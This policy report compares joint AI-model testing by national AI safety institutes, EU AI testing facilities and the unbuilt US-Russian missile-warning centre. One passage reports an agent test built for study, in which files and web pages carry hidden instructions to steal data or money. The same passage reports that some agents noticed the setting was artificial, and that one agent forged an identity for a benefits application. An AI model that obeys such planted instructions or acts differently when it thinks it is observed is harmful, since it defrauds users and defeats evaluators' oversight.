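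The institutes also tested whether another AI model could replace the human judges, which would make such tests much cheaper. Its verdicts differed from the human judges' on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then helped. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested explained what the hair would need and suggested consulting a professional. The AI judge accepted this because of the warnings, but the human judge rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

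Some problems in the test questions were found only because evaluators from several countries took part. Canada's evaluators pointed out that T.S. Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about misusing *The Waste Land* did not test for a violation there. A single national laboratory could mark the answers to such a prompt wrongly even if it translated the prompt perfectly.

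The agent test was harder to run because the models had to act as well as answer. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment service, and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller about 23 per cent, well below the rates in the language test.

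These pass rates probably overstate the danger. An agent could fail some innocent tasks by refusing them or being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30 per cent of innocent tasks went wrong in execution. The results also come from a single run in each language, and each task accounts for 0.64 of a percentage point. Some agents noticed that the setting was artificial. One created a fake identity for a social security application and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It might have behaved differently if it had thought the application was real.

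AI judges did worse in this test than in the language test. Two of them assessed the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. While error rates are this high, a member that wants a reliable result in its own language needs people to read the transcripts. Those people are perhaps the most valuable thing the members bring to the network, and a shared laboratory would have to hire them or borrow them from the members.

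### A cheaper way to run a cyber test

In the cybersecurity strand of the agent test, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights) on 119 hacking exercises. They started with ten attempts per exercise and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the token. The teams then varied the settings to learn which ones mattered.

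Most of the variations had little effect. Seah and colleagues found no significant change from rewording the instructions or removing individual tools. Doubling the token allowance barely helped, even though one model had used up its tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder benchmark. Both models' gains had largely levelled off before one million tokens. Running more than five attempts did not noticeably reduce the uncertainty of the results.

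A small institute could use these findings to save a lot of money. At the original settings, a full run for one model could use up to 119 × 10 × 2.5 million tokens, or about 3 billion. With five attempts and a limit of one million tokens, the maximum is about 600 million, a fifth as much. The saving may not carry over to newer models, which may well make better use of long attempts, so the institutes would need to repeat the experiment periodically.

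### Who ran the models

Ten members were named on the joint tests, but they did unequal shares of the work. In their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record which institutes designed something, ran models, or worked on results that another institute had produced. This gave 29 records, one for each institute in each test, since the United States did not take part in the agent test. They found no joint test later than July 2025.

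The lead institutes ran models in every test. Singapore and Britain each led and ran models in all three tests, and Australia ran models in two tests without leading either. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Across the tests, 13 of the 29 records show an institute running a model. Seven more are blank because the pilot's report names only its leads, and in the remaining nine the institute contributed in other ways, mostly by translating, checking or analysing. The number of institutes that ran models rose from three in the pilot to four in the language test and six in the agent test.

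Kenya's role also grew. In the language test, its staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the agent test, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools the tasks needed. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform, using its own scoring method. Kenya could therefore add a local risk to an international test without controlling how the test measured it.

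Adan and colleagues describe this as participation without authority. They argue that national poverty cannot fully explain it, because Canada is rich and its part in the tests was much like Kenya's. They also note that the AI judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member, and Kenya had no documented way to run the judges itself. They do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

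The study relies on documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's, so an institute with no recorded model runs may still have done some. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya were refused a larger role or preferred the one they had. An institute with good linguists and few engineers might sensibly volunteer for the language work. The team plans to conduct interviews, which could settle this.

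### What Britain and the United States spend

The two best-known institutes have very different budgets. Britain's AISI gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is almost nine times the $10 million that CAISI has received in each recent year. The $100 million that Representative Obernolte wanted for CAISI would put it only slightly ahead of AISI. The comparison is rough because AISI's money also covers research. AISI has about 100 employees, so its funding comes to about £660,000 per employee, far more than salaries alone would require.

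The extra £120 million that Britain promised AISI in October 2026 will widen the gap. The government's announcement, as reported by CNA and The Straits Times, does not specify the period the money covers, so the yearly increase is unclear. Over three years, for instance, it would be £40 million a year. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the amount in euros, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The article converts 100 million of the currency into $134 million, which fits the pound, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* gives the laboratory's funding in pounds.

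Both institutes are small compared with the companies they test. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA. AISI's yearly funding is less than 1 per cent of that.

### When Washington asked developers to wait

Almost all the models in the joint tests were open-weight, so the institutes could download them without asking permission. Access to unreleased models is less dependable. AISI's access changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, even though Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

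Anthropic gave AISI an earlier version of its Mythos model in April. It then left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, the first time it had done so with any of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. AISI was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

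Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

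There is a reasonable argument for the American position. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each extra copy or login adds to the risk of a leak. The request was also only for a delay. But AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even a few days of American review could use up the time in which British findings might still influence the release.

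On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the report. The reversal meant that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against their own government, but Anthropic could still decide to keep a future version of Mythos inside the United States.

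Neither Britain's intelligence ties with Washington nor AISI's larger budget protected the institute's access to models. A laboratory owned jointly by ten governments would probably have more trouble, since the developer and the American government would have to be comfortable with staff from all ten. Because the network includes the United States, its members could at least negotiate a fixed order of testing in advance, with a maximum number of days for the American review and a guaranteed period for the others afterwards. AISI would then know when to have staff ready.

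### Sharing methods instead of a building

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that it achieves a lot for very little money and that nobody had to negotiate a host-state agreement first. In the pilot, weekly meetings and some exchanged code were enough to find an error of six percentage points. Institutes can also reuse each other's methods. The cyber strand of the agent test used a version of one benchmark that CAISI had built, although the United States did not take part in the test.

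The main objection is that a member can take part for years and still be unable to repeat a test. If Singapore publishes a result for Kiswahili, Kenya can check the answers but has no documented means of rerunning the test when the developer updates the model. Adan and colleagues note that the public record shows no right for Kenya to rerun the agent test or reuse its materials. They propose giving every participant direct access to models and computing for several years, on written terms. Each participant would also lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring.

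For the tests published so far, this objection has less to do with hardware than it might seem. Vij and colleagues put the language test's questions and scoring measures into Moonshot, which anyone can use, and both models tested are open-weight. Computing for the cyber strand would not be expensive either. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the maximum of 3 billion tokens would cost $3,000 per model, and the reduced settings about $600. A member that cannot repeat such a test is more likely to lack engineers who know the software, or a computing account that its finance department will pay for.

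The leads also depend on the other members. Singapore can run Kiswahili prompts, but because the AI judges are so unreliable, it needs Kiswahili speakers to interpret the answers. Kenya's staff could in principle repeat their part of the language test with some rented computing, but Singapore would need them or people like them to repeat it properly. This gives the smaller members some bargaining power if they want to run more of the next test.

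Universities and governments outside the network are in a worse position, because the published report on the agent test identifies its models only as A to F, so they cannot repeat the test exactly. This fits badly with the rule the members later agreed in San Diego, that others should be able to replicate a reported result. The members may have had good reasons to withhold the names, such as avoiding a public ranking of products.

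The objection is much stronger for unreleased models, and changing the method would not answer it. If only AISI has access to a model, the other members have to trust its results, even though the pilot showed how far competent teams can differ. Two institutes with separate access could check each other's results, but the developer would have to agree and, after September, so would the US government.

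A small common fund could solve the more ordinary part of the problem without a shared building. If each of the ten members paid $200,000 a year, the resulting $2 million could cover computing for any member that wanted to repeat a published test. It could also pay several engineers to work for a few months at a time in institutes that have never run one. The members would have to decide who employs the engineers and who approves the bills, decisions they have been able to avoid while each institute pays its own costs.

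## The European Union's AI testing facilities

The European Union already has a common budget, permanent staff and a binding law, which are much of what the network of AI institutes would need for a shared laboratory. The law, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI products, such as software that helps doctors read scans, and general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can also pay for testing from an existing programme, so a new project does not have to wait for a treaty.

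The EU pays for both product testing and risk testing. In product testing, a firm finds out whether its farm robot or scanning software works in a real field or hospital. In risk testing, testers check a powerful model for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a weapon. The two need different staff and security. So far the EU has put far more money into facilities for product testing, and has mostly hired contractors for risk testing.

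| Arrangement | What it tests | Who it serves | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | AI products and robots close to market | Firms, with subsidies for small ones | About €220 million | Running since 2023 |
| Union AI testing support structures | AI products on the market | Public authorities | €1.5 million for a pilot | Pilot contract awarded |
| AI Office technical assistance | Systemic risks of general-purpose models | The Commission | €9.08 million | At least one contract awarded |
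| EU evaluation capacity | General-purpose models, including their cyber abilities | The Commission and developers | To come through a dedicated call | Planned for 2027 |
| Secure testing platform | AI used for cyber defence | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | Users cover their own costs | Planned for late 2026 |

### Product testing for firms

To test a weeding robot, a start-up needs a field, a crop and someone who can measure the results. According to Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, access to such test sites is often limited and costly, which slows small firms in moving from prototype to sale.

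The EU has four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), each a network of sites. They are agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. According to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, the TEFs help firms integrate, test, validate and demonstrate products at "technology readiness levels" 6 to 8. On this nine-point scale, level 6 is roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions and level 8 is a finished system that has passed its tests, so the TEFs are not meant for firms that have only an idea.

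The EU and its member states split the cost of the facilities equally. The European Commission's *Final online information and matchmaking day for Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL) calls* (2022) gives the planned EU share as €30 million each for farming, healthcare and manufacturing, and €20 million for cities. These add up to the €110 million over five years reported in the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions*, and national funding brings the total to €220 million. The facilities have 128 partners from research, industry and public organisations.

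The Commission expected to open the competition for this money in February 2022, and the projects started on 1 January 2023, according to the European Office of Cyprus. Less than a year is quick for setting up a shared facility across several countries. No parliament had to ratify anything, and the partners included organisations that already had laboratories. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, coordinates the French partners in three of the four projects.

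Any European company developing AI or robotics can apply for a test, but LNE sets narrower conditions for a subsidised one. The customer must be a start-up or a small or medium-sized firm in the EU, with a prototype aimed at the right readiness level and a product that fits the facility's sector. It must also confirm that it is eligible before buying the service. TEF-Health's coordinator, Petra Ritter, promised small health firms free or reduced-cost services, according to Via Ritzau's *European Testing and Experimentation Facilities xTEF are open for business*. EU state aid rules, which restrict public subsidies that could distort competition, limit such discounts.

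This pricing makes it hard to judge demand from the number of users, because a firm may accept a free test that it would never have paid for. The number of firms that come back and pay full price, or that change a product because of test results, would be more informative.

The pricing also creates a problem for the end of 2027, when the five years of funding run out. In its launch release, FIWARE, an open-source software foundation, promised "new and permanent ways" to bring AI to market, but that would require continuing income. A TEF with a budget of €50 million, the middle of the Commission's range, spends an average of €10 million a year. If it charged a hypothetical €20,000 per service, it would need 500 paying customers a year to replace that money. It could manage with fewer, since part of the €50 million went on equipment that it won't have to buy again soon. But the small firms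 it was set up to help pay the least, so a TEF funded by fees would probably have to attract larger companies.

The EU may well continue with temporary grants. Tiko Pro, a funding consultancy, lists a forthcoming call for a generative AI facility with an indicative budget of €10 million and a duration of two to three years. The EU would pay half and member states up to half. Bidders would need participants from at least three countries, including national funding bodies. Requiring those bodies to take part would settle the national share at the start, but the project would again need a source of income after three years at most.

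FIWARE compares the TEFs to Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests cars. The comparison is a little generous, because Euro NCAP rates cars for prospective buyers, while a TEF's customer is the product's developer. The TEFs can also support regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out its product under a public authority's supervision. A government would not learn from either service whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

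### A laboratory for market inspectors

National market surveillance authorities check that AI products on sale follow the rules, and can order companies to withdraw or recall them. But an authority that suspects a medical AI tool of missing tumours in some patients may not have the engineers to prove it, and the 27 member states would struggle to each hire a good team.

Under *Article 84* of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall designate one or more Union AI testing support structures". *Recital 152* states that their purpose is to support enforcement and strengthen the member states' capacities. EuroAccess, a guide to EU funding, lists their main tasks as giving technical and scientific advice, developing new ways to analyse AI systems, making tests reliable, and testing products when an authority, the AI Office or the Commission asks. Only public bodies may use them, so a firm that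 wants a test before launch would have to go to a Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) or a private laboratory.

The European Union's AI testing facilities are a strong case for sharing because all their users apply the same law. If inspectors in Portugal and Finland have doubts about the same product, both can use the results of one test. The members of the AI institutes' network have no common rulebook and had to work out in their pilot why their scores differed.

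The obligation to designate a structure does not itself create a laboratory. To prepare for one, the European Commission offered €1.5 million for a pilot, described in its *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024). The winner had to test its approach on some AI systems, train inspectors, advise authorities and contribute to technical standards. It then had to deliver a tested set of procedures and tools, training material, and recommendations for a long-term facility. The listing shows that the contract has been awarded.

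Bids were due by 29 May 2024, two months before the AI Act entered into force. The Commission could move that early because the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund for digital projects. It was also paying the pilot's full cost, so no member state had to find a matching share. Still, the €1.5 million budget is small for so many tasks. At €100,000 per person per year, it would employ five people for three years and leave nothing for computing.

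In the call document, the European Commission dealt with the problem of clearances by restricting the participation of organisations from outside the EU. It did so because the work could involve sensitive information about AI used by police or in critical infrastructure, which a foreign government might force them to disclose. Firms established in the EU but under foreign control could take part if they met certain conditions. A group of states without such a common rule would have to argue about each supplier.

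How much a full facility is used would depend on how active the inspectors are. An authority that opens two AI cases a year will not send many products for testing, however good the laboratory is. The pilot's training may therefore increase later demand as much as its testing tools do, since an inspector has to recognise a suspicious product before asking anyone to test it.

### Buying tests of frontier models

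The rules for general-purpose models are stricter when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission can request information about a model, request access to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

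The AI Office started buying outside help a year before these powers began. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of its tender at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five lots each cover one area of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive use of AI in cyber attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people
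- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way a model interacts with society

Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

For each of these risks, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could come about. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires them to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. A biological scenario might begin with a person who has no laboratory training and wants to make a pathogen. The contractors could list the steps, identify the one where a beginner is most likely to fail, and write a test of how much an AI model helps with it. The threshold would be the score at which the AI Office should start to worry.

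The contractors also build new evaluation tools that only the Commission may use. This keeps the tests from developers, but other governments cannot easily benefit from the work unless the Commission shares it.

The CBRN contract went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit. SecureBio (2026), which will write the biological tests, announced the award on 3 February 2026 and names the other members as SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says the work will last three years. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, values this lot at €1.8 million and the cyber lot at €2 million. If the CBRN contract is worth the full amount, it pays €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 for each of the six organisations, which might cover about one specialist in each. The AI Office is buying part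 of the time of people who also work for others, which is much cheaper than employing a full team but gives it less control over when they work.

SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, the American institute. The United States and the EU therefore share some expertise through a supplier, without any agreement between them. SecureBio can use what it learns on one contract to improve its work on the other, within the limits of confidentiality. But if its specialists overlook a route to a weapon, both governments may overlook it too. Both could also need the same few specialists in the week a new model comes out.

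The AI Office is still working out some of the conditions for outside evaluation. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and 19 organisations commented. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. On 27 November, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The call covers basic questions, including what evaluators should see, how long they should stay and when the developer may delay publication. The Commission can still request access to a model in the meantime.

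### Plans for a European evaluator

The European Commission is looking for evaluators, but its July 2026 plan says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. Anthropic's Mythos made this shortage more urgent, because most European bodies had no access to it when Britain's institute was testing it, as ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) reports. Member states and other EU institutions had been pressing the Commission for a strategy since the model's launch in April, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*.

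The Commission plans a competition to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which should be operating in 2027 and must cover cybersecurity. The capacity would test models and their safeguards independently, support the AI Office and help developers meet their obligations. It would not certify models as compliant.

A testing facility that serves both the AI Office and the companies it regulates could face conflicting demands. Developers are more likely to share details with an evaluator that won't pass everything to the AI Office, while the AI Office needs an evaluator that doesn't depend on developers' fees. The Commission could pay a retainer that covers the core staff, and developers could pay a published price per test, so that losing one angry customer would not put salaries at risk.

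The plan also includes a cheaper shared facility, a secure platform where public bodies and infrastructure operators can try out AI for cyber defence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are to organise it. A power company could test how well a model finds weaknesses in a simulated copy of its network before using the model on the real one. The organisers intend to adapt existing simulations where they can. Participants bring their own tools and access keys for the models, and cover their own costs.

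This arrangement needs little shared funding, but an operator cannot test a restricted model there without a key. The Commission is therefore writing guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance will not oblige developers to give access. It should include a contingency plan in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states.

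### Whether a law creates demand for testing

The EU's experience gives some support to the idea that a law with penalties creates demand for evaluation that voluntary agreements do not. The code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the riskiest models to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and they must give the resulting reports to the AI Office. The AI Office's €9.08 million tender also grew out of its duties under the AI Act. The Commission would have to explain why it had stopped enforcing a law, whereas a government can let a voluntary partnership fade when ministers lose interest.

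Britain's example shows that ministers who are worried about AI can fund a lot of testing without a law that requires it. AISI gets £66 million a year, more than seven times the value of the whole tender, and obtains the models it tests by agreement. This comparison leaves out what the AI Office spends on its own staff. The TEFs also started before the AI Act existed, because governments wanted to help firms sell products.

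A law may also create demand for evaluations without bringing work to a shared facility. A developer that needs an outside evaluation can hire an established American or British organisation that already knows its models. The planned EU capacity would have to compete with these evaluators on skill and speed. Its one advantage would be the AI Office, a likely regular customer with its own reasons to prefer an evaluator in Europe.

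Getting access to models is the harder problem. According to ECO, Anthropic withdrew its newly released Claude Fable in June 2026 after the White House barred it from giving foreign citizens access, and the model returned only at the end of the month. The Commission could not yet demand access to models. If Washington imposed a similar ban now, a developer might have to choose between obeying it and obeying a Commission order to open a model for evaluation. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports concern that Europe's access to frontier models depends entirely on foreign powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the July plan would bring no new legislation.

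The Commission can punish a developer that sells a model in Europe and refuses to have it evaluated. AISI had no such power when Anthropic left it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. The threat of punishment works best for models that already earn money in Europe. A developer with an unreleased model can keep it out of the EU until the developer is ready to cooperate, and European companies would then wait longer for the model.

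## The US–Russian missile-warning centre that was never built

The United States and Russia agreed to create the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow, where officers from both countries would have monitored missile launches side by side. Unlike the European Union's members, the two countries had no common budget or law to build on. The centre never opened, even though the agreement took effect on the day the two presidents signed it, the project was cheap, and both militaries had already tried out the idea.

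The centre was meant to stop a false alarm from starting a nuclear war. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. According to the Clinton Library, the rocket resembled an American submarine-launched Trident missile at higher altitudes, and Russian nuclear forces went on high alert before they established that it was harmless.

The United States had its own interest in how well Russia could detect missiles. Steinbruner explains in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. American satellites could detect a large attack a few minutes after launch, and ground radar would confirm it about fifteen minutes before impact. Russia's warning system, inherited from the Soviet Union, had gaps in coverage, so Russian commanders were more likely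 to mistake something harmless for an attack.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share warning data in September 1998. Clinton was facing impeachment, Yeltsin's health was failing, and their officials had prepared little. Talks stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. They resumed after Vladimir Putin's election, and he and Clinton signed a memorandum on 4 June 2000. The two countries planned to convert a schoolhouse north of Moscow into the centre by June 2001. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* put the cost at $7 million, less than CAISI, the American AI institute, now receives in a year.

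### What the presidents signed

Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in Public Papers of the Presidents, each country would appoint a head of the centre, and the two heads would have equal rights. Each side would report, in "near real time, if possible", launches that its own satellites and radars had detected. It would process the data before sharing it and would not reveal which sensor had produced it.

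The appendices divide the exchange into three phases (White House, *The President's Trip to Europe*, 2000). The first would cover the two countries' own long-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. The second would add their other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 kilometres or a peak altitude above 500 kilometres. In the third, each side would also report other countries' missiles heading over or towards American or Russian territory, and any launch that might confuse the other side's warning system.

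A report would have given the time of launch to the minute, the place, the type of missile, its direction in whole degrees, where and when it was expected to land, and whether it was one of several. Steinbruner considers these details too crude for predicting where a missile would land. On a flight of 8,000 kilometres, an error of one degree in direction moves the landing point by more than 100 kilometres, which supports his view. The reports would also have carried no margins of error, so Russian officers would have had trouble comparing them with their own data. But Russia would have received much the same information as America's allies, and American officials sincerely regarded this as a major gesture.

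The staffing plan shows how many support staff a small secure facility needs. Each country was to supply 12 operators, in six crews of two, but the full staff would have been 16 Americans and 81 Russians. The Russians included 50 security staff, six kitchen workers and four cleaners and groundskeepers.

The two governments would split equally the costs of setting up and running the centre. Each would supply equipment, which it would continue to own, and pay for its own staff's travel and medical care. A side statement, the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000), made every financial obligation "subject to the availability of funds". Congress or the Russian government also had to authorise spending on the building and its equipment where national law required it, and equipment transfers had to comply with export laws. Neither president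 could therefore guarantee his country's half of the costs, and a government would not have broken the agreement if funds were unavailable.

Under the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Privileges and Immunities* (2000), published in Public Papers of the Presidents, Americans at the centre would have the same protection as the US embassy's administrative and technical staff if the embassy listed them among those staff. The statement covered individual employees but did not settle whether Russia could sue the American government or a building company.

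The memorandum postponed the two hardest issues that a host-state agreement would normally settle. Article 9 left taxes and customs duties until the two sides had agreed on the centre's design. Article 15 required them to negotiate liability for damage and allowed no construction, apart from design work, until those agreements were in force. The centre was meant to start operating 365 days after signature, so the negotiations and then the construction had to be finished within a year. A hundred days of testing could follow before regular exchanges began.

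### Who pays the tax, and who pays for damage

By 2001 the project had stalled because Russia demanded that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official working on the centre, described the dispute at a seminar that year and said the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled it within two months. Fox News now carries the report of his remarks under a 2015 date.

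The tax was awkward because the governments had promised to share the cost equally. Suppose the United States contributed equipment worth $3.5 million, half the planned cost, and Russia taxed it at a hypothetical rate of 20 per cent. The Americans would pay another $700,000, bringing their total to $4.2 million. That money would go to the Russian treasury, reducing Russia's net cost to $2.8 million and changing the equal split to 60 to 40.

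Article 9 gave the United States a good argument, because it required any agreement on taxes to be consistent with the equal division of costs. One solution was to count the tax towards the American half. The United States would then have supplied about $2.9 million of equipment and paid about $0.6 million in tax, and Russia would have covered the rest of the building's cost. Each government would have spent $3.5 million, net of the tax revenue Russia received.

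This would have corrected the shares but not eased American officials' fear that concessions on tax and liability in Moscow would set a precedent that could cause problems elsewhere. An official who wanted the centre could still reasonably refuse the tax. If other American programmes abroad involved $400 million of equipment, for instance, a 20 per cent tax on it would cost $80 million, more than eleven times the price of the centre.

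The liability dispute was about who could sue if something went wrong. For example, an injured passer-by might sue the building company, or the Russian state might sue the American government for damage to the site. The United States wanted Russia to give up such claims against the American government, its employees and its contractors. Russia saw no reason to exempt a company renovating an ordinary building.

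In June 2001, the month the centre was due to be finished, George W. Bush and Putin met in Slovenia. Steinbruner reports that the building then stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, where local teenagers were said to drink.

### The legal experts' meeting of June 2008

The governments were still negotiating seven years later. The State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a leaked cable, describes a day of talks in Moscow led by John Arbogast for the United States and Alexander Bavykin for Russia. Jamison attended as deputy head of the American delegation. The cable is an American account, and the Russians might have described some of their concessions differently.

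The Americans had taken their draft on liability from a 2006 protocol on plutonium disposal that the two countries had already negotiated. Bavykin objected that the centre would contain no nuclear material and asked what damage the Americans expected. Arbogast gave as examples a drunken visitor destroying computers, an accident in the car park, and a design fault that worsened the damage to nearby buildings in a terrorist attack. He agreed that none of these was likely but wanted rules in place, as in other joint projects between governments.

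Bavykin then argued that the 2000 statement on immunity already covered liability. Carl Tierney, a Pentagon lawyer, replied that it protected individuals, whereas the new text dealt with claims between states. Bavykin said he did not object to this, because he did not expect Russia to sue the American government. But he wanted contractors to carry insurance and answer to Russian law, and said his ministry could not tell the Duma, Russia's parliament, that building firms would be immune.

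The two sides also disagreed about a NATO agreement on the status of visiting forces, which Russia had accepted in 2007. The Americans wanted to apply it to claims by third parties and anything else their draft had missed. Colonel Yevgeny Il'in of the Russian defence ministry answered that the agreement covered joint exercises and operations under a NATO partnership that did not include the centre.

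By the end of the morning, the Russians had accepted, subject to approval in Moscow, that the two states would not sue each other and that American government staff would have qualified protection. Both delegations agreed that Russian subcontractors would be subject to Russian law. Jamison pointed out that almost all the contractors' workers would probably be Russians employed by subcontractors, under an American company managing the project. This left the liability dispute concerning little more than that one company, which could presumably have bought insurance and added the premium to its bill.

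The delegations made less progress on tax. Bavykin was a liability specialist and had not studied the American text closely, while Il'in said it was a matter for the finance ministry, which had sent nobody. He wanted to remove contractors from the tax exemption and to change "any" equipment brought in for the centre to "necessary" equipment. Tierney warned that taxing contractors could leave the United States paying more than Russia. Arbogast asked whether an answer might come within two weeks, and Bavykin said it could take longer.

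The choice of building was no longer settled. The memorandum had named 16 Tayninskaya Street, but in July 2008 the State Department's *U.S.-Russia JDEC Experts Meetings* (2008) referred to a building "that will be selected". The document proposed talks in Moscow in early August on site security and tax, with legal talks in Washington on 24 September as an alternative. The site-security talks were to answer Russia's September 2007 request for the American requirements.

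### Two revivals and an expiry date

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the project in July 2009. Their joint statement said experts were "intensifying dialogue on establishing" the centre, which would become the basis for a system open to other countries. Joshua Pollack, an arms-control analyst, welcomed the move in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Statement on Missile Defense Issues* (2009) but noted that the project had languished since the Clinton years.

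In a further statement on 24 June 2010, the presidents promised to establish "a mechanism to exchange data" on launches and said experts would meet soon to begin work, according to Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*. By then, the two countries had been making agreements on the subject for twelve years. The memorandum had been due to expire after ten years, on 4 June 2010, unless both governments agreed to extend it.

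Collina wrote in July 2010 that the centre had still not been set up, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later wrote that the two countries had never built it. The Clinton Library's guide to its papers on the project describes a centre in Moscow staffed 24 hours a day, but this was only planned.

### Legal obstacles or lack of interest

Officials who worked on the centre blamed the legal terms, as Jamison did in 2001 and the State Department did in 2008. Under Article 15, construction could not start until a liability agreement was in force, even with the presidents' support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also attributes the failure to tax and liability issues.

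Steinbruner puts more weight on politics. In his account, both security bureaucracies treated the 1998 agreement as largely symbolic and did not want to reveal how their warning systems worked. Bush came to office suspicious of Clinton's projects and less willing to work with Russia, and put the agreement under review. When he and Putin met in 2001, they apparently did not even try to resolve details such as Russian tax policy, which Steinbruner acknowledges had stalled the project. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* also says that Bush's inauguration "effectively suspended the project", but it is summarising Steinbruner's study and is not independent evidence.

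The 2008 meeting suggests that the legal problem was solvable. The two countries had already agreed on liability for plutonium disposal, which is far more dangerous than running a warning centre. Within a day, the Russians also went from questioning the need for new liability rules to provisionally accepting most of the American draft. If both governments had given their lawyers the same instructions in 2001, they could probably have reached that point years earlier.

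The precedent mattered to American officials, and Bavykin expected trouble in the Duma, so indifference was only part of the reason the centre was never built. The project's low cost made these problems worse, because a $7 million centre was hardly worth an exception that might apply to much larger programmes. The governments could have added a clause limiting the terms to this centre, but somebody senior would have had to overrule the lawyers who objected, and no president seems to have put much effort into that.

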